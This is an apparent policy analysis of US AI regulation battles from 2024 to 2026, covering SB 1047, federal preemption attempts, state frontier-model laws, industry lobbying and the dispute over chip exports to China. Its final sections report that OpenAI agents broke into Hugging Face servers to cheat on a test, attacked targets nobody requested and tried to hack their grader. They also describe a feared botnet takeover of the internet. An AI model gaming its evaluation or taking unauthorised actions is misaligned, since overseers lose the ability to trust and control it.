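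Neither company estimated how long the bill would delay a model. Fortune (2024) reports that Wiener and his allies called the opponents' claims nonsense. Supporters also argued that the bill mostly wrote into law what developers had already promised the White House and a summit in Seoul. A legal duty to keep those promises would hardly have slowed companies that were already keeping them. It might have delayed companies that weren't, but their failure to keep the promises would have strengthened the case for making them binding.

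According to Bustamante, Wiener removed a planned new regulator and the penalty for perjury from the bill at the industry's urging, and two weeks later the Assembly approved the amended version by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024) did not cite China as a reason for his veto in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he rejected the claim that California had no role in national security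 matters, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

The opponents got the veto they wanted. The race argument may have helped them in private, or by leading California's members of Congress to oppose the bill, but Newsom's stated reasons do not support it. His first objection would even be a reason to regulate smaller developers, the opposite of what Andreessen Horowitz wanted.

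### The moratorium of 2025

The industry then turned to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but excludes measures without a direct effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the ban so that states could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they agreed not to regulate AI for ten years, the Texas Tribune (2025) reports. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, warned that a loophole put all $42 billion of the states' broadband money at risk.

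The moratorium on state AI laws was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Its supporters repeatedly cited China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called ending state AI laws a matter of national security, StateScoop reports. Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who voted to remove the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China". He also predicted that if the United States lost the race, it would face a generation of Chinese economic dominance.

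Most of the Republicans who resisted did not dispute the rivalry with China. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skremetti, acknowledged the risk of "competition from China" in his post opposing the moratorium. He had read the moratorium's text and worried that its broad definitions endangered state laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Cruz answered that the moratorium exempted laws of general application. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* supports him on this point.

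Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some child safety and consumer laws, but she then abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz himself voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it (Brodkin, 2025, *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*).

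The margin exaggerates how badly the China argument had done. The Texas Tribune had reported a few days earlier that most of the 47 Democrats and at least four Republicans opposed the measure, which was about enough to defeat it. Once the compromise collapsed, the moratorium's remaining supporters had nothing to gain by going on record against child safety laws. Still, Cruz could not unite his own party behind the moratorium, even with a Republican majority, a willing White House and heavy use of the China argument.

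Cruz's argument implied that the Senate surrendered the AI race that night, but "surrender" was plainly the wrong word. The following spring, a Commerce Department analysis still put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. This is a weak test of his argument, because few state laws on frontier models had taken effect by then.

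### The defence bill and the December order

Trump revived the idea in November 2025, urging Congress to set a single federal standard and warning that without one "China will easily catch us" (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). His allies tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, where a security argument ought to do well. David Sacks himself led the White House's late push, Fisher Phillips reports. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, gave up in early December, saying the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*). The final text left preemption out after strong resistance from both parties, according to MeriTalk.

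Trump signed his own order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December. It begins with a premise also found in the companies' submissions, that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Trump names no adversary in the text. He complains that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, which is the only one of his objections that has much to do with how fast American companies can work. He also complains that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models and that some state laws reach beyond the state's own borders.

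The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state laws it considered burdensome, and states on that list would lose part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws, but told them to exempt those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. The child safety exemption gave Blackburn part of what she had fought for.

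By June 2026 the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld any money, according to the Associated Press report *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026). The pressure still worked in some states. In Utah, a bill modelled on laws in California and New York stalled after the White House sent lawmakers a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed". In Florida, the House refused to take up Governor Ron DeSantis's bill on chatbots, and its speaker said Trump had made clear that the federal government should be in charge. Republicans run both states and were responding to a president of their own party, so it is hard to know how much the legislators cared about China and how much about avoiding conflict with Trump.

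### The 2026 federal drafts

The White House sent Congress its framework for a national AI law in March 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years in return for some federal rules. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The industry's allies had asked for ten years of preemption in May 2025 and settled for five that June, but the compromise fell through.

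This draft also met opposition. The safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the union federation AFL-CIO and the ACLU opposed overriding the states, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). A Democratic House commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Scalise supported preemption in general but looked to a different committee to write the bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry groups objected as well, though the newspaper considered the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action.

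Trahan sold the draft as a way to meet AI's threats "without smothering American innovation", with no warning about Beijing in the statement Roll Call quotes. Preemption was now part of a negotiation over what federal rules the industry would accept in exchange, and an argument against rules in general is little help in settling that. In late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, and a court fight was under way over Colorado's, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

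### The laws that states passed

Newsom signed a second Wiener bill, SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed the first, SB 1047. It was the country's first law aimed specifically at frontier models, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious safety incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. Wiener had dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, audits and "reasonable care" standard, so much of what the campaign against that bill had achieved remained in place.

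New York followed with the RAISE Act, whose main author in the state Assembly was Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, then signed it about a week after Trump's order. Like SB 53, it requires developers of the largest models to adopt protocols against catastrophic misuse and failure.

The Illinois legislature went further with SB 315, which borrows from the California and New York laws and adds an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. SB 1047 had also required audits, which Andreessen Horowitz cited as one of that bill's burdens. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. Levy reports that it was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's decision in mid-June 2026. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threats: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

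OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 that spring. Chris Lehane, who had told the White House in 2025 that state laws gave China an advantage, now spoke of "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws that together create a national standard. A charitable explanation is that SB 315 resembles laws OpenAI already had to obey, so it adds little compliance work, while fifty different laws might have added a lot. But Lehane's 2025 submission had asked for relief from all state rules on frontier model security, with no exception for matching ones. Congress did not grant that relief, and OpenAI then came to accept matching state laws.

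These laws were part of a wider movement. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon all passed restrictions on chatbots, according to Levy. The industry did win some concessions. Under pressure from its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, Colorado weakened its 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems before it took effect. Levy attributes vetoes and retreats like this one to governors who feared burdening the industry, a concern that need not involve China.

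### The case for a single national rule

The companies had a serious complaint about state laws. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, state legislators had nearly 1,000 AI bills pending in mid-2025, and about 100 laws were already in force. A developer trains one model for the whole country. If Illinois demands a test that no other state requires, the company must run it for everyone or stop selling in Illinois, so the strictest state can set the rule for people who never elected its legislature. State legislators also have little reason to consider the harm to companies elsewhere or to the country's position against China. If the United States is going to trade some of its lead for safety, there is a good case for Congress to make that decision.

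Small companies suffer most from conflicting rules. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that supported the moratorium, said a patchwork would "crush startups" in the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee's AI provision*. Wiener had tried to protect startups from SB 1047 with the $100 million threshold. Andreessen Horowitz replied that training costs were rising so fast that many startups would soon cross it, and that the bill also covered companies that modified someone else's large model. Cruz argued that in the 1990s the United States regulated the internet lightly while Europe regulated it heavily, and that American companies outpaced European ones.

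Bores, whose own bill was among the targets, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was a poor long-term outcome. He told Tech Brew that states had been coordinating to keep their laws similar, and that the real question was whether Congress was solving the problem. In his view, the industry was pushing in 2025 for a ban on state laws with no federal standard to replace them. After the vote, Blackburn answered in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* that states can act quickly when a new problem appears and Congress can later choose the best of their laws as a national standard.

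Bores's point seriously weakens the case for the 2025 proposals. The complaint about fifty different rules is an argument for a single rule, which could be strict, while the warning about China is an argument for fewer rules, whoever makes them. The moratorium's supporters complained about the fifty different rules, but they proposed removing state laws without replacing them, which would leave developers with no AI-specific rules. Only the warning about China could justify that. The 2026 draft fits the patchwork complaint much better, because it offers some federal rules in exchange.

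Like Lehane's submission, these arguments included no estimate of how much state laws would delay American models. The cost of those laws could matter to a start-up but be negligible for frontier developers, which spend billions of dollars on each generation of models.

### Advertising, lobbying and campaign money

Meta funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 warning that the United States was in an AI race with China and must "protect America's competitive edge". The group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, told the Texas Tribune during the moratorium fight that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". He later accused Chinese propagandists of trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and said lawmakers who wanted more regulation, such as Bernie Sanders, were falling for this propaganda.

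AI companies and other interested businesses spent a record $130 million on AI lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic both set company records in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists working on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists and 170 percent more than three years earlier, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). These totals cover every AI issue, from chip exports to copyright, and include companies on opposite sides, such as Anthropic, which was lobbying for tighter regulation.

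The largest new group was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched it in August 2025. It raised over $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The group mainly sought a single federal law that would preempt state AI laws. A major pro-industry super PAC made Bores one of its targets while the RAISE Act was still waiting for the governor's signature. Meta set up two super PACs, one for California and one for candidates in other states.

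### Polls and experiments

Americans were pessimistic about AI throughout this period. In a University of Pennsylvania poll that Axios reported in 2026, 17 percent expected it to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade. This is weak evidence about whether the race argument persuaded them, because the argument is meant for people who dislike AI but would dislike Chinese AI more.

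In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach, asked American voters to choose between a careful approach that would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans chose caution. The wording favored that choice, because the cautious option included protection from foreign adversaries, while the fast option included no warning about the possible consequences of a Chinese lead.

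Gallup avoided some of this problem in a spring 2025 survey of about 3,000 adults, conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project. Eric Schmidt founded the think tank, which takes competition with China very seriously. Eighty percent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The question made this tradeoff clear but left out China, so it measures how people feel about slower progress in general.

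In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, tested whether the argument about a race with China changes minds, using an experiment in a survey of 2,000 American adults. They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist text about staying ahead of China in AI, one on the dangers of an arms race, one on humanity's common interests, or no text. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race. The nationalist text made no significant difference. The arms race text lowered support for military investment.

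This suggests that the race argument may not be good at persuading the public, but the experiment is old and its questions were about weapons. A few sentences in a survey are also much weaker than years of advertising, and respondents who already believed in the race had little room to become more convinced. Asking people about a state safety law, with and without a warning about China, would be a closer test of what the American Edge Project was trying to do.

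### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, as Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Pro-AI super PACs got almost nothing in return for the industry's money, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a column by Casey Newton of Platformer.

By Gage's count, however, super PACs on the industry's side had spent $27.9 million on races by 6 November, less than the $44.4 million spent by groups campaigning for AI safety or against the large technology companies. Two of the anti-industry groups set out to defeat eleven candidates, all of whom lost. Some of them would have lost anyway in such a lopsided year, and Leading the Future's opponents also had more money, so the results are not clear evidence of what voters thought of its message.

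Of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 went against the industry. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity. OpenAI had told the White House that building this infrastructure quickly was essential to beating China. If Goldman is right, local voters obstructed that construction more than any law on frontier models had.

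People vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills, or because it would be at the end of their road, so we can't conclude that voters weighed the race with China and rejected it. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but Hashim, who has long criticised the race argument, thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. He predicts that Congress will pass a bill on frontier models in early 2027 and that Trump might even sign it.

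### Where the argument won and lost

| Who decided | Outcome for the industry | Part played by China |
|---|---|---|
| Governor of California, 2024 | Won: veto of SB 1047 | Prominent in the campaign, absent from Newsom's reasons |
| Senate, July 2025 | Lost, 99 to 1 | Central to Cruz's case |
| Congress, December 2025 | Lost: no preemption in the defence bill | Central to Trump's appeal |
| President, December 2025 | Won: order against state laws | "Adversaries" in the text, China in Trump's public case |
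| Utah and Florida, 2026 | Won: bills stalled | Indirect, through loyalty to Trump |
| California, New York and Illinois legislatures, 2025 and 2026 | Lost: all three passed frontier bills, though SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047 | Did not stop the bills |
| House, June 2026 | Undecided: three-year draft met opposition from both parties | Minor |
| Voters, November 2026 | Lost on data centres; no direct vote on state AI laws | Part of Leading the Future's message |

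The argument had its clearest success with a president who had believed it before the campaign began, but he could not abolish a state law by himself. In Congress, its supporters had to persuade people who had something specific to lose, such as Tennessee's protection for musicians or a new Texas law on children's safety. Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti could agree that competition with China was a real risk and still reject the argument, because nobody had shown him that Tennessee's laws would decide the outcome.

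## The dispute over selling AI chips to China

Unlike state AI laws, export controls exist because of fear of China. Nvidia wants looser controls and Anthropic wants tighter ones, partly because they define winning differently. Nvidia thinks America wins if the world's AI runs on American products, while Anthropic thinks America wins mainly by having the most capable models, well ahead of China's.

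### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "America must win the global AI competition" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). His first principle was that the United States does best "when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", and his second was that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Together these principles allow sales to China, as long as the chips are slightly less advanced than the best and American buyers can still get all they need.

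Nvidia and its supporters have argued since 2025 that if Chinese AI companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will buy from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that also makes AI chips. Huawei would then have the money and customers to improve its products, and Chinese programmers would write for its software instead of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. China has a large share of the world's AI developers, many of whom release their models openly, so developers elsewhere might find that the best free models run best on Huawei's chips. Huawei could then sell whole data centres across Asia, Africa and the Middle East. On this argument, if China keeps buying from Nvidia, its developers will stay on American software and their money will pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

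The argument for selling chips to China is weakest in assuming that Chinese customers would keep buying them. The Chinese government has wanted to replace American chips for years, and in August 2025, weeks after Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. It is also unclear what the United States would gain from keeping these customers. Their dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software earns the company money and lets Washington threaten to cut off supply, but Chinese laboratories can train models on the chips for as long as the supply continues.

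Nvidia has a clear commercial interest in selling to China. China accounted for about $17 billion, or 13 percent, of its revenue in the financial year to January 2025, and Huang has said the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. AMD, an American rival that also sells AI chips to China, has joined Nvidia in lobbying against tighter controls.

### Anthropic's case for withholding

In May 2026, during President Trump's summit in China, Anthropic published *2028*, a paper describing two possible futures. Its starting point is that AI models have improved for more than a decade mainly because developers used more computing power. According to the paper, Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few chips. China cannot make enough of its own because it lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and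 cannot produce high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

Anthropic says Chinese models are so close behind because Chinese companies get around the export controls. They smuggle chips, rent them in foreign data centres, and use what Anthropic calls distillation attacks, in which they open thousands of fraudulent accounts on American AI services and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic puts the current American lead at "at least several months". It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed these routes.

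The paper also predicts that a big lead would grow. Laboratories with more chips can run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI models increasingly do some of this research. On this view, a chip sold to China in 2026 does more damage than one sold in 2030, because the models it helps train will help build their successors.

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and each country's political stability during the economic upheaval. It ranks intelligence first but warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. It also wants the government to promote exports of American AI. Both companies therefore want American technology to spread through most of the world. They disagree about sales to China itself and to foreign data centres that serve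 Chinese customers.

Anthropic responds to Nvidia's point about Huawei by arguing that selling chips to China could lose America some of the foreign markets that Nvidia wants it to win. In the paper's pessimistic scenario, Huawei and Alibaba build many data centres in poorer countries using older Chinese chips. They can spare these chips for export because American ones, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, meet much of the demand inside China.

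The paper is less convincing on whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. It notes that Beijing launched its big semiconductor programmes years before the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers are still struggling. But chipmakers need customers as well as government money, and the controls gave Alibaba a stronger reason to buy inferior Huawei chips. Anthropic may still be right that the effect is too slow to matter by 2028.

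Anthropic also argues that in a close race, governments could become reluctant to regulate AI "for fear of falling behind". It thus treats the race argument as a danger and chip controls as a way to weaken it. A two-month delay for safety testing is easier to accept with a lead of 20 months than with a lead of six. This reasoning is sound, but American technology companies have warned about China since 2017, under very different estimates of the lead, and a longer lead might not stop them.

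Anthropic sells access to models, so it loses no sales from a ban on chip exports, which also holds back its Chinese competitors. It also needs enormous amounts of computing power while chips and memory are scarce, and restrictions on Chinese buyers leave more for American ones. But it gave up some revenue in September 2025 by barring Chinese-owned companies from its services, which suggests that sales aren't its only concern.

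### How much computing power China has

Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Both are forecasts, and the second assumes the policy Anthropic recommends. Huawei's output could also grow even as it fell from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's, if Nvidia's grew more than twice as fast.

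Figures that make Huawei look stronger usually compare individual products. Huang told Bloomberg in May 2025 that Huawei's technology was probably comparable to the H200, then one of Nvidia's better chips. A month earlier, the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked chips, had almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's leading 72-chip system but needed nearly four times the electricity. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's. Huawei can build a competitive system by using five times as many chips, but it cannot make many chips, which limits how many such systems it can build. The comparisons support Nvidia's claim that Huawei is a serious rival, but they don't show that it could meet China's demand, let alone the world's.

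China's computing power also depends heavily on American chips. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary in Fortune, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. That was roughly a third of the country's total computing power, which implies a total of about two million H100s. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, attributes a quarter of China's AI computing to chips rented abroad. The two groups may have counted different totals, so adding the fractions would be risky. US regulators have also approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. If most of these were H200s, which match the H100 in raw processing speed, regulators have approved more computing power than Epoch thinks smugglers had delivered.

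These numbers look rather good by Nvidia's definition of winning, because even Chinese companies that break the law to get chips are building on American hardware, but by Anthropic's definition they mean the United States is giving away its main advantage. More accurate estimates of China's chip supply would not settle this dispute, because the two companies disagree about what counts as winning.

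### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The Biden administration leaned towards the definition that Anthropic now uses. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The following month the administration began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, which it would refuse by default. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers. After the government tightened its limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with them.

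The Trump administration has used both definitions. In April 2025 it started requiring a licence for the H20 as well, telling Nvidia that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it said it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while keeping the best chips back. This was Nvidia's argument, but Lutnick also linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales.

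Neither the administration's goal of American dominance in AI nor the H20 chip changed between April and July. The premise that America must beat China was compatible with both the April and July decisions.

President Trump went further after meeting Xi Jinping, China's president, in South Korea that October. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is a far stronger chip than the H20. Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing, benefit taxpayers and protect national security. Most of these benefits would exist even if China had no AI industry. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, subject to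 conditions on security and supply.

Trump's two 2026 summits with Xi brought more objections. Axios reports that during the May meeting, Democratic Senator Chris Coons argued against giving China access to Nvidia's best chips, while Republican Senator Jim Banks warned the administration that it had to win the race and manage the security risks at the same time. Senate Democrats held a news conference to pressure Trump during the September meeting, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were lobbying the White House that month to remove or soften chip restrictions in the annual defence bill.

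### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

In November 2026 Huang stepped down from Nvidia after reports of a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed. The Singapore company had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US authorities suspect it of helping China get restricted chips. They also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, which Beijing denies. He says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. Nvidia's board reinstated him after 11 days.

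The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access while he was gone. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. Earlier controls covered only the sale of chips, so a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Unless the buyer is American, sellers also need a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the risk of smuggling is high.

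Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier developer uses to train a model. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across several sites. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule does not cover systems that recommend products or videos, which helps companies like ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

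Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips, so the Fortune commentary is too harsh when it says the rule covers hardware but not renting. A more serious weakness is that sellers need a licence only if they know whom the data centre serves. A seller deceived by a customer may not know, although the rule requires sellers to investigate.

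Officials justified the rule on military grounds, citing weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. But in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), they also committed the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The same rule formally repealed the Biden-era diffusion rule. OpenAI had wanted to abolish the diffusion rule's caps on sales to friendly countries. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the new restrictions in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying they would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

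Anthropic had asked for limits on foreign data centres in May, but its paper probably had little to do with the rule. The House had already voted 369 to 22 for a bill on the same subject in January, and the scandal explains the timing better than the paper does.

### Congress and Huang's testimony

The scandal also revived several bills. Lawmakers were pressing for at least four, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026):

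- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make companies track where their advanced chips are.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that the House passed in January, would let the Commerce Department control the renting of chips directly.

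Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said a consensus was developing in favour of limits, but the former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to leave chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the industry. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly backed the chip measures for the first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three bills were to go into the defence package, and that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Trump's H200 decision had not allowed Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would mainly stop him from allowing them later. Congress had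 not yet passed the package.

Scott presided over Huang's testimony the same day. In his opening statement, he said that losing the race was "not an option", but also that it was "not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). For Scott, the race was about who would control machine intelligence. He agreed with Huang that America had to win, but rejected the definition of winning behind Nvidia's case for selling to China. Once everyone accepts that there is a race, a company can get the policy it wants by persuading officials to measure the lead in a particular way.

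Huang did little to support his definition at the hearing, because he spent much of his written statement on compliance. He admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). But for years he had said he was certain this wasn't happening, CBS News reports in *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, accused him of dismissing warnings about national security, according to PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026).

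Smuggling damages Nvidia's credibility more than its argument, because China's ability to get the chips illegally could justify either enforcing the controls better or allowing the sales and taxing them. Nvidia still had support at the top of the administration. Trump had called Huang twice during his absence, and Vice President Vance had offered to let officials reassure the board about his return, according to Mollman and Feldman.

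The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", whereas Scott talks of dominance. She wanted the same export controls as Scott because she objected to the Chinese military using American technology. Export controls appeal both to people who want America to win the race and to people who want less of a race, while Nvidia's case for selling chips does not appeal to both groups.

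## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development and the replies that cited China

In the disputes over state laws and training data, AI companies warned about China and officials decided whether to accept the warnings. In the second half of 2026, several of the same companies' leaders asked for AI development to slow down, and officials replied that China would get ahead.

The first proposal came from company staff in July, when 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to deliberately slow automated AI research, so that the option would exist later. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.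 Signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist.

The employees agreed with the companies' lobbyists that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But the employees concluded that the United States needed a way for everyone to slow down together, whereas a lobbyist would conclude that it should keep going.

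*As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that they published the statement shortly after the news that an OpenAI model had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test. Neither the US nor the Chinese government looked receptive. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had just told American diplomats to promote US AI products and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of resources, and Hajdari saw no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down.

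### Amodei's plan

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

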